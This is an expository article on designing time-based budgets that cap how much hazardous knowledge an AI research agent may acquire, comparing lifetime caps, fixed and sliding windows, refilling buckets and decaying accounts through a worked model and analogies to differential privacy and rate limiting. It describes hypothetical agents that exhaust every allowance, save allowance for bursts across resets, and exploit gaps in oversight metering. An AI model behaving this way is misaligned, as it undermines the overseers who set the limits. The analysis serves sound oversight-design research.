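# Time-based budgets for hazardous research knowledge: windows, refills and decay

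## Knowledge budgets and the ways time can enter them

A knowledge budget limits how much hazardous knowledge a researcher may acquire. Hazardous knowledge means findings that, alone or combined with others, bring their holder closer to a dangerous capability, such as engineering a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. The researcher can be a person or an AI agent, a system built on a language model that plans its own steps, runs code and reads papers with little supervision. An overseer who sets a budget accepts that useful research will turn up some hazardous knowledge, and tries to keep the amount small instead of forbidding it outright. The budget can be one total for the researcher's whole working life, or it can depend on time. A time-based budget may reset every month, refill slowly, stop counting knowledge acquired long ago, or shrink.

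AI agents now do enough research for such limits to matter in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous. This is one company's measurement of its own AI research, so it doesn't carry over to biology or chemistry. CORE-Bench, a public test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also shows rapid progress. It gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and checks whether the model can reproduce the results. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had reached the top of the scale.

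### What goes wrong with a single total

Suppose an agent's reward rises with every discovery, and some discoveries require hazardous knowledge. Its overseer sets one total. Allowance that the agent leaves unspent earns it nothing, so it has reason to spend the lot, and after that it sits at the limit for good. An agent in this state is saturated: it has used all it may use and would use more if it could. (An agent whose work needs little hazardous knowledge never gets there, and the budget makes no difference to it.)

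Saturation is risky because the overseer cannot know exactly where to put the limit. The limit should lie below the danger threshold, the stock of knowledge at which a dangerous capability comes within reach, but nobody can locate that threshold precisely. A saturated agent stays as close to it as the rules allow, so a single finding whose hazard the overseer underestimated, or that the agent came across by accident, could take it over the threshold. An agent that usually holds half the knowledge it is allowed has room for such mistakes. A time-based budget would be attractive if it kept the agent away from the limit and also reduced the total it learns, but it may only change when the agent learns.

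Two quantities matter here. The stock is all the hazardous knowledge the agent holds now, and the flow is what it adds per unit of time. Danger depends on the stock, while most time-based rules act on the flow. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which models how software agents drift into safety violations, contains a strict version of a stock: a record of the most sensitive data an agent has accessed so far. That record can rise and never fall. Once the agent has read a set of credentials, its exposure can't return to "none". The model tracks access to data, not scientific understanding, but the same thing holds for a research agent on the first of the month: its allowance is new and its memory is not. (Whether anything else removes knowledge is an empirical matter.)

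As of October 2026, no deployed system or published experiment seems to hold an AI research agent to a time-based budget for hazardous knowledge. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from a worked model and from budgets in privacy engineering, rate limiting, online learning, public finance and radiation protection.

The most similar designs in AI safety track risk instead of knowledge. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives an agent one safety budget for a whole workflow, subtracts the risk accumulated so far, and checks whether the remainder covers the risk still ahead. *FinHarness* (2026), a guardrail for agents that handle financial transactions, uses time in two ways. It keeps a risk score for the session in which older contributions decay, and it uses a window of the last five scores to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should check the next step. Both designs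 track how dangerous the agent's conduct looks during one task, but they don't limit what the agent knows afterward.

### Six rules

Every budget needs a meter, a rule that sets how much of the budget each new piece of knowledge uses and adds up the total. With a meter, an overseer can limit this use in at least six ways. One of them, the lifetime cap, ignores time and is the baseline for the rest.

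| Rule | What the agent may do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cap | Spend up to a single total that never refills | A gift card that nobody can top up |
| Fixed window | Spend up to an allowance that resets in full at set dates, such as every 30 days | A phone plan whose data allowance starts afresh on the first of the month |
| Sliding window | Spend up to a limit in any stretch of a given length, wherever the stretch starts | A painkiller label that allows eight tablets in any 24 hours |
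| Refilling bucket | Draw on an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum | A hot-water tank |
| Decaying account | Keep a running total under a limit, where past spending counts for less as it ages | A coffee drinker who judges the next cup by the caffeine still in the blood |
| Shrinking allowance | Spend an amount per period that falls over time | A smoker who cuts down by a few cigarettes each week |

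Engineers call the refilling bucket a token bucket. Budgets can also differ in rollover, which carries unused allowance into a later period, as when a phone company adds last month's leftover data to this month's. An overseer can choose whether to include rollover in a fixed window. A refilling bucket has a form of rollover built in, because unused allowance accumulates up to the bucket's maximum. A sliding window has none, so an agent that uses little in one month still cannot exceed the usual limit later.

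The lifetime cap limits the stock. A shrinking allowance also limits it if the amounts fall fast enough to add up to a finite sum. Fixed windows, sliding windows and refilling buckets limit only the flow, so the stock can keep growing for as long as the agent works. The decaying account is the easiest to misread because its running total looks like a stock, but that total is discounted and can stay level for years while the undiscounted total climbs. An overseer can combine rules, for example by setting both a monthly allowance and a lifetime cap.

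### Why put time into a budget at all

If the stock is what matters, a lifetime cap limits it directly, but once the agent reaches the cap, it can never again take up a project that touches the hazardous domain, however valuable the project. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that scientific knowledge is commonly dual-use, meaning that the same facts serve helpful and harmful ends, and that broad suppression could impede medicine, public health and defensive research.

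*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for language models that answer questions from the public, any defence which bounds the leakage of dangerous information also limits what honest users can learn. In its simplest defence, the model sometimes returns a blank instead of an answer. If blanks are worthless to an honest user, the model's expected usefulness falls in direct proportion to how often it returns them. Privacy engineers face the same tradeoff in practice. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that give each user a privacy budget and should stop using that person's data when the budget reaches zero. Because the data is still useful, some operators reset the budget after a set period, regardless of how much the system has already used.

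A second reason is that old findings may become harmless. Andersson and colleagues give an example from privacy, where a person's location a minute ago may be more sensitive than their location last week. Some hazardous knowledge also becomes less dangerous with time. A software flaw is dangerous until the vendor repairs it and users install the repair, but a working method for making a toxin doesn't become harmless in this way. An account that discounts all findings by age alone would discount the toxin method along with the software flaw, so this reason holds only where the overseer can tell which kind of finding the agent has made.

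The third and probably most practical reason is that slower accumulation leaves time for review. Human attention is already scarce. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them reach a human. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company as Claude writes more of the code. The boards that vet research on people and animals may also have to handle many more proposals once AI systems generate them, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026).

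A slower flow gives a reviewer a chance to notice that an agent's findings have begun to fit together, and to stop the agent before the next refill. This works only if the reviewer checks the findings and has the authority to intervene. Otherwise, a slower flow only delays the agent in reaching the danger threshold. Delay helps if defences improve in the meantime, but it helps less than a limit would. None of the three reasons is grounds for expecting the agent to use less than its full allowance.

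### Differential privacy, the best-developed budget for information

Differential privacy already has an information budget with exact accounting. It is a mathematical definition that limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as relatively mature and deployed by large technology companies and the US Census Bureau, but still lacking standards.

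It works as follows. A curator holds a database and adds random noise to every answer before releasing it. Take two versions of the database, x and x′, that differ only in one person's record. The curator's procedure A satisfies the definition with parameter epsilon (ε) if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S].

If the privacy loss is ε, swapping one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0, the output reveals nothing about that person. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an observer who sees the output gets only a hint. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) stress in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* that the increase in a person's risk is proportional to e^ε, which makes a loss of 50 radically different from a loss of 1.

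Privacy losses from separate outputs add up. Suppose the curator releases two answers, each with fresh noise. Each answer can be up to e^ε times as likely under one version of the database as under the other. Because the two draws of noise are independent, these factors multiply to e^(2ε), so the total loss is up to 2ε. Intuitively, an observer who keeps asking the same question can average the noise away. Smith's lecture notes *Advanced Composition* (2025) give the general result that k steps with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most kε, even when the choice of each step depends on earlier answers. Under a relaxed definition, which allows a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, the total grows only with the square root of k.

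These composition theorems make it possible to budget epsilon. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the budget to money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. Giving one part more makes its answers more accurate but leaves less for the others. The total does not depend on when the losses occur. Andersson and colleagues therefore call resetting a privacy budget very problematic. In the worst case, for instance when the system goes on using old data, the loss is the budget multiplied by the number of resets.

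In the comparison with a research agent, the observer corresponds to the agent and the protected data to the hazardous domain. Each experiment the agent runs or paper it reads corresponds to one noisy answer, and epsilon to the amount added to the meter. Differential privacy's worst-case assumption, that the observer keeps every answer and combines them all, is also sensible for an agent with a good memory.

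The comparison fails in two ways. First, a curator controls how much noise to add, whereas the overseer of a research agent can seldom blur an experiment's result and mostly has to permit or refuse the experiment. The second, more serious problem concerns the adding up.

### No agreed unit of hazard

Under epsilon's proved addition rule, an observer can learn no more from all the outputs together than the sum of the separate losses. Hazardous knowledge has no such general rule, because two findings that are harmless apart can be dangerous together. Chatbot safety has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) built a monitor that scores whole conversations, because filters that judge one exchange at a time miss harm that builds up across harmless-looking exchanges.

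The closest thing to an epsilon for hazard comes from Glukhov and colleagues. They take a harmful question with a known correct answer and record the probability that an adversary's model assigns to that answer, before and after it has questioned another model. The leakage is

p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)].

The logarithm measures how far the adversary's confidence has moved. The factor in front gives more weight to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 than to a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, which has the same ratio but is much less worrying. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limited addition rule for this measure. If each exchange leaks at most ε in expectation, then k exchanges leak at most kε plus an extra term for the dependence between answers. This term is zero under some assumptions, for example when the answers are independent given what the adversary already believes. The theorem covers only defences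 that ignore earlier exchanges.

This is real progress for a model that answers questions from the public. It leaves a gap for a research agent, because somebody must write down the harmful question and which answers count as dangerous before metering can start, and a discovery is often an answer that nobody had written down.

The measures in practical use are rougher. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark as the most mature instrument. This is a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security, with sensitive material removed before release. The survey considers a passing score a weak check because it covers only behaviour on the test questions, not what an agent can accomplish with tools in a working loop. *SciHazard* (2026) introduces a new score for the harmfulness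 of scientific answers and reports that its agreement with expert judgement is 90% better, in relative terms, than that of the strongest earlier method. A gain that large suggests the measurement is still far from settled. The same benchmark found harmfulness scores more than 32% higher for agentic systems with deep research abilities, the kind of system a knowledge budget would have to cover. But it grades answers one by one, keeps no running total of what a system has learned, and provides no way to convert its scores into correct answers on the weapons benchmark. Two laboratories using different measures could both announce a 30-day allowance of ten units and permit very different amounts of danger.

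## One research agent under six budget rules: a worked example

This example compares the six rules using a model with invented numbers. One agent works for 360 days and forgets nothing. A meter counts the hazardous knowledge it acquires in units, and at first every unit adds the same amount of danger. The danger threshold is 50 units. The basic allowance is 10 units, and any rule that needs a window uses 30 days.

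For a fair comparison, the four rules that give allowance back (the "renewing rules") should do so at the same long-run rate. The fixed window and the sliding window both permit 10 units per 30 days, an average of 1/3 unit a day. The refilling bucket therefore holds at most 10 units and gains 1/3 unit a day. The decaying account has a ceiling of 10 units and keeps 29/30 of its running total each day, so an account at the ceiling loses 1/3 unit overnight. The shrinking allowance starts at 2 units a day and falls by a fifth daily, and any unused allowance lapses at the end of the day.

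### An agent that always wants more

Suppose the agent takes every unit as soon as the rule permits it. Under the lifetime cap, it takes 10 units on day 1 and none afterwards. Under the fixed window, it takes 10 units on days 1, 31, 61 and so on, for a total of 120 over the twelve windows in 360 days. The sliding window produces the same dates, because the units taken on day 1 no longer fall within the latest 30 days on day 31.

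The refilling bucket starts full. The agent empties it on day 1 and then takes each day's refill as it arrives, so its stock after t days is

stock(t) = 10 + (t − 1)/3,

which comes to about 130 on day 360. Network engineers draw the same line for data traffic. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* plots the total data a sender has sent against time, and a sender that obeys the rule can never cross a line that starts at the bucket's size and climbs at the refill rate. That is a firm bound at any given moment, but the line never stops climbing.

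The decaying account works differently and arrives at the same place. If d(t) is the running total on day t and s(t) is that day's spending, then

d(t) = (29/30) × d(t − 1) + s(t), with d(t) never above 10.

The agent spends 10 on day 1. Each night the total decays to 9.67, and each day the agent spends another 1/3 to bring it back to 10. The account shows 10 every evening for a year while the agent's actual stock grows to 130.

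Under the shrinking allowance, the agent takes 2 units on the first day, then 1.6, then 1.28. It has 8.9 units after ten days, and its total approaches but never reaches 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10.

| Rule | Stock on day 360 | Day the stock reaches 50 | Most that any agent can take in 2 days | Most that any agent can take in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cap | 10 | Never | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed window | 120 | 121 | 20 | 20 |
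| Sliding window | 120 | 121 | 10 | 10 |
| Refilling bucket | About 130 | 121 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Decaying account | About 130 | 121 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Shrinking allowance | Just under 10 | Never | 3.6 | Just under 10 |

The agent reaches the danger threshold on day 121 under all four renewing rules, because their long-run rates match. Under the two windows, the fifth batch of 10 units arrives that day. Under the bucket and the decaying account, the agent's stock reaches 10 + 120/3 = 50 units that day.

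An overseer could choose a smaller allowance. At 4 units per window, the agent ends the year with 48, just below the threshold. But it must stop there, because a thirteenth window would bring the stock to 52. A renewing rule limits the total only if the agent also has a date on which it stops for good, and the two together are in effect a lifetime cap.

### Bursts across a reset

The renewing rules differ in how much an agent can learn at once. An agent under the fixed window can save its 10 units for day 30 and spend another 10 on day 31. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) describes the same weakness in programs that limit how often a user may call an online service. A fixed-window program keeps one counter per user and resets it to zero when a new window starts, so a user whose requests straddle the boundary can make double the permitted number. A sliding-window program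 prevents this by recording the time of every request, deleting entries older than the window, and counting the rest.

Guan estimates that storing the extra records for a million users, with a limit of 100 requests per user, takes 800 megabytes of memory, compared with 16 for the fixed window. An overseer with a few hundred research agents would hardly notice the difference, so saving memory is no reason to accept the fixed window's bursts.

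The refilling bucket prevents a double burst within two days but not within a month. An agent that finds the bucket full can take 10 units at once and 9.7 more from the next 29 daily refills, for a total of 19.7 units in 30 days. *ALBUS* (2023), which presents a detector for bursts in network traffic, gives the general rule for a leaky bucket, the mirror image of a refilling one. The bucket raises an alarm exactly when the traffic in some stretch of length w exceeds the leak rate times w plus the bucket's size. So a bucket with the same long-run rate as a sliding window can let through nearly twice as much in some months. An overseer who needs a strict monthly limit must use a sliding window or a smaller bucket.

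The decaying account behaves like the bucket only if the agent spends every day. If the agent instead takes what it can once every 30 days, the bucket is full again each time, and the agent collects 120 units in the year. The decaying account falls only from 10 to 3.6 in 30 days, which leaves room for 6.4, so the agent collects about 80 units in the year.

None of this changes the earliest date on which the stock can reach 50, but it affects what a reviewer has time to notice. Under the fixed window, an agent that holds 30 units can take 10 on day 120 and 10 on day 121, reaching 50 in two days. Under the sliding window, an agent that reaches 50 on day 121 has held 40 since day 91, so a reviewer has a month to look at those 40 units and stop the agent.

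### A shrinking allowance can still add up to too much

An allowance that falls every day is not necessarily safe, because the total can still grow without limit. Suppose the allowance on day t is 2/t units, which gives 2 units on the first day, 1 on the second and about 0.67 on the third. Nicole Oresme proved in the fourteenth century that a series of this kind has no finite total. Days 3 and 4 together allow at least 1 unit, because each allows at least 2/4. Days 5 to 8 also allow at least 1, because each of the four allows at least 2/8. Every doubling of the time adds at least one more unit, so the total eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

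In practice, this schedule is harmless. It permits about 13 units in 360 days and would take some 110 million years to permit 50. A schedule that falls slightly more slowly becomes dangerous much sooner. If the allowance on day t is 2 divided by the square root of t, it drops to 0.2 units by day 100. Yet an agent that uses the full allowance every day passes 50 units on day 175 and holds 73 by day 360. The daily figure improves throughout, so an overseer needs to check the total.

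Statisticians met the same problem in planning endless series of tests. Each test of a hypothesis carries some chance of a false alarm, and over enough tests a false alarm becomes almost certain. One solution is alpha-spending, which *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) explains as background to its own method. The statistician gives each test a small error allowance, chosen so that the allowances never add up to more than a fixed total, alpha, however many tests follow. The guarantee is strong, but later tests have so little allowance that they seldom produce a discovery.

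A research agent would face a similar drawback. By day 31 the model's shrinking allowance has fallen to 0.0025 units, so the agent could not start a valuable project that came up then and needed even half a unit. Under the lifetime cap, the agent could at least save its 10 units for such a project.

### An agent that wants only a little

An agent whose work needs only 0.2 units a day uses up its lifetime cap of 10 units on day 50 and has to stop. Under the shrinking allowance, it gets the full 0.2 units a day for eleven days. The daily amount then drops below 0.2, and the agent never learns more than about 3.1 units in total.

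Under the sliding window, the agent uses 6 units in any 30 days, which is 60% of the limit. The bucket refills faster than the agent draws from it, and the decaying account levels off at 0.2/(1 − 29/30) = 6. By the measure that made saturation worrying, this agent looks ideal, because an unexpected finding worth 3 units would not break any of these limits.

But the agent's stock passes the danger threshold on day 250 and reaches 72 on day 360, the same as it would with no budget. Saturation has disappeared because the limit no longer restricts the agent.

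This result holds generally for steady demand. A renewing rule with allowance A and window W constrains an agent only if the agent's demand exceeds A/W a day, here a third of a unit. An agent with higher demand reaches its limit whenever the rule allows. One with lower demand avoids saturation, but the rule doesn't reduce its total.

The sliding window can do slightly more to reduce the total when demand is uneven. Suppose the agent starts a project every 60 days and each project needs 12 units. The window now delays every project, because the agent can take only 10 units at the start and has to wait 30 days for the other 2. If the project can wait, the agent still learns 72 units in the year. If the last 2 units are useless when they come late, the agent skips them and learns 60. The window reduces the total in this example only when it makes some research not worth finishing.

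### Impatience, diminishing returns and rollover

An agent that grabs each unit at once is an extreme case. Economists study more patient spenders through the cake-eating problem, in which somebody owns a cake that never grows back and decides how much of it to eat each day. The cake corresponds to a lifetime cap. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, a lecture on the problem, sets out the trade-off. The eater is impatient, so a reward tomorrow counts only β times as much as the same reward today, where β is a number below 1. But returns diminish, meaning that each further spoonful on the same day brings less pleasure than the one before. Impatience favours eating early, and diminishing returns favour spreading the cake out. If γ measures how fast returns diminish, the best plan is to eat the fraction

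1 − β^(1/γ)

of whatever is left each day.

Iskhakov's lecture notes cover the case of logarithmic returns, where the agent uses a fraction 1 − β of its remaining budget each day. With 10 units and β = 0.8, it takes 2 units on the first day, 1.6 on the second and 1.28 on the third, the same amounts as in the model's shrinking allowance. Such an agent would follow that schedule under a lifetime cap of 10 even if an overseer didn't impose it.

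A more patient agent uses its budget more slowly. With β = 0.999 per day, it takes 0.01 units on the first day and about 3 in the whole year. It stays far below its limit even though the rule contains nothing about time. This qualifies the case against lifetime caps, because an agent reaches a cap quickly only if it is impatient or its returns barely diminish.

Under a fixed window, the patient agent no longer has a reason to save its allowance, because whatever is left on day 30 disappears. It now uses all 10 units each month, spread almost evenly, and holds 120 units after a year instead of 3. This assumes that it never runs out of hazardous things worth learning, and an algorithm trained by trial and error may only approximate the best plan. Government departments whose budgets expire at the end of the year face the same incentive.

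Rollover restores the reason to wait, because unspent allowance keeps its value, but it also lets the agent save up for a large burst. If unused allowance carries over without limit, an agent that learns nothing hazardous for four months has 50 units on day 121. It can then go from zero to the danger threshold in one day, and a reviewer who checked it the evening before would have found nothing hazardous. The agent that wants 0.2 units a day would spend 72 units over the year and save another 48. The refilling bucket prevents this buildup by never holding more than 10 units, although an agent whose bucket is full loses its next refill if it waits.

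### Pieces that become dangerous together

So far, every unit has added the same amount of danger, which favors rules that reset. But hazardous findings combine, as ideas do in some models of economic growth. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) builds such a model on the observation that new ideas are often combinations of existing ones. In an earlier model, *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), knowledge builds on itself because every new idea can combine with the old ones.

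Suppose each unit is one piece of knowledge. An agent that collects 120 pieces can form 120 × 119/2 = 7,140 pairs. A meter that resets after every 10 pieces, and compares each piece only with others collected since the last reset, checks 45 pairs per window and 540 in all. It misses the other 6,600 pairs, about 92%, because their pieces fall in different windows. If the agent collects one piece every three days and a sliding window compares each piece with the nine before it, the meter checks 1,035 pairs. For groups of three, the resetting meter checks an even smaller share, 1,440 out of 280,840.

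Most pairs are worthless. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* considers 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs, most of them nonsense like chicken ice cream, and assumes that 1% are viable. If 1% of the research agent's pairs were dangerous, which is also only an assumption, there would be about 71 of them, and the resetting meter would have checked about 5. Weitzman argues that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating new ideas than in processing an abundance of them, so the agent may never notice most of its dangerous pairs. But an overseer can't count on that, because AI systems are good at working through large numbers of possibilities.

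The remedy is to price each new piece by what it adds to everything the agent already knows. If H(K) is the danger of a body of knowledge K, then the price of a new piece x is

price(x) = H(K with x) − H(K).

The amounts deducted for each piece then add up to the danger of the whole collection, regardless of the order in which the pieces arrive or how often the allowance resets. Officials who handle state secrets apply a similar principle. *Compilation* (2013), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations on aeronautics and space, allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association that no single item reveals. The leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues has the same before-and-after form as these deductions.

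Suppose each piece adds 1 unit of danger plus 0.01 for every piece the agent already holds, so the first piece adds 1 unit and the hundredth adds 1.99. The agent now reaches the 50-unit threshold at 42 pieces instead of 50. If the fixed-window meter ignores pieces from earlier months when it calculates these amounts, the agent can collect 9 pieces a month, or 108 in a year, and passes the threshold on day 121. If the meter counts every piece the agent holds, the same monthly allowance permits 9 pieces in the first month and only 5 in the last. The agent then collects 80 pieces in the year and passes the threshold on day 151.

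Correct prices make the meter accurate, but they only delay this agent by one month and do not stop it, because the allowance still renews. To keep the danger below 50, the overseer also has to cap the sum of the prices, though measuring H is still the harder problem.

### What the delay is worth

An agent with no budget could reach the danger threshold of 50 units on day 1. The renewing rules postpone that by 120 days. Suppose defenders use the time to repair software, stock vaccines and improve screening, fast enough to raise the threshold by 0.2 units a day. Under the refilling bucket, the agent's stock grows by 0.33 units a day, so the gap closes by only 0.13 units a day and the agent reaches the threshold on day 301 instead of day 121. If the threshold rises by a third of a unit a day, as fast as the stock grows, the agent never reaches it. A renewing budget then protects as well as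 a lifetime cap would, and the agent can keep working.

Several recent models of how fast AI development should go contain equations for this effect. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, and the hazard is multiplied by e^(−S). The calibrated model adds 0.086 units to S each month, or about 1.03 a year, so a year of research multiplies the hazard at every later stage by about 0.36. At the same rate, the 120 days that a renewing rule gains would multiply it by about 0.71, which is a large benefit for a rule that doesn't limit the total.

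That figure deserves little weight. The model is about a worldwide loss of human control over AI, not one agent's knowledge of toxins or software flaws. And *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which also treats safety knowledge as a stock, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard, which it calls its central unknown.

Slow progress also carries risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides the danger into state risk, which builds up with time spent at a given level of capability, and step risk, which comes with each gain in capability. Slower progress increases state risk but doesn't reduce step risk, which depends on how far capability advances. For the research agent, state risk would include the chance that somebody steals its notes while it stays at 40 units for a month. The step from 40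 to 50 is as dangerous on day 121 as on day 1, unless defences have improved in between.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause in development ends the step risk, while the state risk continues but falls as safety knowledge grows. A lifetime cap has roughly this effect on a single agent. Once the agent has used its 10 units, it takes no further steps, and the danger from what it already holds can decline. Under a renewing rule, the agent keeps taking steps, so defences have to improve enough to offset the risk from each one.

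### When a refill is justified

A new month is not in itself a reason for a refill. The overseer has to point to something else that has changed.

One such change is a fall in the hazard. If 3 of the agent's 10 units concerned a software flaw that users have since fixed, the overseer can restore only those 3 units. The overseer can also restore units when defences raise the danger threshold, as long as someone estimates by how much. A decaying account restores allowance by age alone, without that estimate.

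The agent can also regain allowance when it no longer has the knowledge, for instance after the overseer restores it from a copy made before it learned the material and deletes its notes. Deleting the material changes little if the agent could look it up or rediscover it in an afternoon.

A new field of research can justify a new allowance if it is independent of the old field. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to user data. Its system, Sage, divides a company's incoming data into blocks, for example one per day, and gives each block its own privacy budget. When the models trained on a block have used up its budget, Sage retires the block for good, and new models have to learn from newer blocks. Sage can go on producing models indefinitely as long as new data arrives fast enough.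 With daily blocks, it gets a new allowance every day, but that allowance covers only the new data and doesn't refill older budgets. *DPack* (2022), which allocates such budgets among competing tasks, also treats each block as a finite resource that can't be replenished.

Even there, the independence is limited. Lécuyer and colleagues mostly protect single events, such as one click, and each event falls into one daily block. Protecting a whole person is much harder, because someone who uses the service every day has data in every block. A research agent would pose a similar problem when its methods carry over from one field to another. A technique for designing proteins may come from work on vaccines and be just as useful for toxins, so an overseer who gave each field a separate budget would miss what the fields share.

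Good results are a poor basis for refilling the agent's budget. In alpha-investing, a more generous relative of alpha-spending, each discovery earns the researcher additional error allowance. This works because the aim is to keep false discoveries to a small share of all discoveries, and each new discovery makes the total larger. But fifty harmless findings don't make a hazardous one less dangerous, and the findings that look most impressive may be those that bring the agent closest to the threshold. Ramdas and colleagues, who improve on alpha-investing, describe "piggybacking", in which allowance earned by earlier successes covers a later run of bad decisions. An agent with a good record and a large balance could do the same.

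Finally, the budget can refill only after a reviewer, who is free to refuse, has examined everything the agent has learned, including how the old and new findings combine. Approving the first refill in effect raises the lifetime cap from 10 units to 20, and the reviewer makes that decision knowing what the first 10 contained. If the reviewer is late, the agent has to wait. If the reviewer automatically approves every request on the first day of each window, the agent is back under the fixed window and reaches 50 units on day 121.

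## Sliding-window privacy budgets

The sliding window has a close counterpart in differential privacy. *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* (Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2014) introduced w-event privacy, which limits the privacy loss in any w consecutive steps of a data stream that may never end. The paper includes a proof of what such a window guarantees and several schemes for spending the allowance well. These schemes give some idea of how a capable spender behaves under a budget that renews.

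### Between one event and a whole life

Their main example is a traffic service that regularly publishes the number of people on each road. The counts help drivers avoid jams but can also reveal where a particular commuter was, so the service adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. One commuter changes the counts at any step by at most 1 in total, so noise with an average size of 1/ε keeps the privacy loss of that step to ε. At ε = 0.1, a count is off by 10 people on average.

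Earlier work offered two kinds of protection. Event-level privacy hides any single event, such as one visit to one place. It needs little noise because each step can use all of ε, but it doesn't hide what a sequence of events reveals. A commuter's positions over an hour may trace a route from a house to a clinic, even if no single position reveals much. User-level privacy hides everything a person ever does in the stream. Because privacy losses add up, the curator has to divide one ε among all the steps. If the stream has no end, the shares shrink toward zero and the noise grows without limit. The curator can avoid this by setting an end date for the service in advance, but few traffic services would accept one.

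w-event privacy lies between the two. It protects any sequence of events that fits into w consecutive steps. With w = 1 it is the same as event-level privacy, and as w grows it approaches user-level privacy and again needs unlimited noise. The curator chooses w to suit the secret, perhaps a few hours for a car journey or a few weeks for a stay in hospital.

A curator can choose a window length w that covers a journey or a hospital stay, because these end. The overseer of a research agent has no similar basis for choosing w, because hazardous findings made a year apart can still combine.

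### The rule and its proof

Two streams are w-neighbours if they differ by at most one person's record at each step and all the steps at which they differ fall within a window of w consecutive steps. A procedure satisfies w-event privacy if the ordinary differential privacy condition, with its factor of e^ε, holds for every such pair.

Suppose the curator uses fresh noise at each step, and the publication at step k has a privacy loss of ε_k. Kellaris and colleagues prove that the procedure satisfies w-event privacy if, for every step i,

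ε_(i−w+1) + … + ε_i ≤ ε.

In words, the losses in any w consecutive steps must add up to at most ε.

The proof takes the ratio of the probabilities of the same series of outputs under S and S′. Because the noise at each step is independent, each probability is the product of the probabilities at the individual steps. The factors cancel at every step where the streams are identical. At most w steps remain, all within one window, and the ratio at each is at most e^(ε_k). Multiplying these ratios adds the exponents, so the result is at most e raised to the sum of the losses in that window, which is at most e^ε.

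The factors from other months cancel only because the comparison is restricted to w-neighbours. If a person's data make a difference in every month of the year, those factors don't cancel, and an observer who kept the old publications can still use what they reveal. The window limits which comparisons the guarantee covers, but the observer's knowledge can keep growing.

### Half a budget for back-to-back windows

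A simpler scheme cuts the stream into separate blocks of w steps, each with its own budget. With w = 3, the first block covers steps 1 to 3 and the second covers steps 4 to 6, so a journey over steps 3 to 5 falls into both. If each block has a budget of ε, the curator can spend all of the first budget at step 3 and all of the second at step 4, which exposes the journey to a loss of 2ε, as in a burst across a reset. A journey of at most w steps can touch no more than two blocks, so a budget of ε/2 per block restores the guarantee.

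The smaller budget doubles the noise and prevents the curator from planning across the boundary between blocks. Kellaris and colleagues prefer the sliding rule, which makes the full ε available in every stretch of w steps.

For an overseer, the halved budget has an advantage. In the worked example, a sliding window of 10 units per 30 days lets the research agent collect 120 units in 360 days. A fixed window of 5 units also keeps the agent to 10 units in any 30 days, but the year's total is only 60, and the agent reaches the danger threshold of 50 on day 271 instead of day 121. Privacy engineers treat the lost allowance as a cost because they want accurate statistics. An overseer who worries about the total gains five months. (The gain comes from the smaller allowance, and a sliding window of 5 units would provide it too, with smaller bursts.)

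### Spending where publication is worth most

The theorem lets the curator divide ε freely within the window. Kellaris and colleagues use two simple schemes as benchmarks. Uniform spends ε/w at every step. The average error is then w/ε, so with ε = 1 and a window of 120 steps, each count is off by about 120 people, which makes the figures for a quiet road useless. Sample spends all of ε on one step and repeats the published counts for the next w − 1 steps. Those counts start out accurate but may soon be out of date.

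Their own two schemes save the budget for steps at which the data have changed. At each step, the curator compares the current counts with the last published ones and publishes new counts only if the difference is larger than the noise they would need. Otherwise, the old counts stand. Because the comparison uses private data and an observer can learn something from whether new counts appear, it also needs noise and a share of the budget. In the basic version of both schemes, the comparison at each step takes ε/(2w), so comparisons use half of each window's budget and publications share the other half. A research agent would similarly use some of its allowance on deciding whether to use more, since it often has to read about a hazardous subject before it can tell whether a project is worth the allowance.

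In Budget Distribution, each publication uses half of the publishing budget that is still available in the window. Once a publication is w steps old, its share becomes available again. Kellaris and colleagues work through an example with w = 3, in which the curator publishes at steps 1, 3 and 4:

- At step 1, all of the publishing budget, ε/2, is available, and the curator spends ε/4.
- At step 2, the counts have hardly changed, so the curator spends nothing on publishing.
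- At step 3, ε/4 is still available, and the curator spends ε/8.
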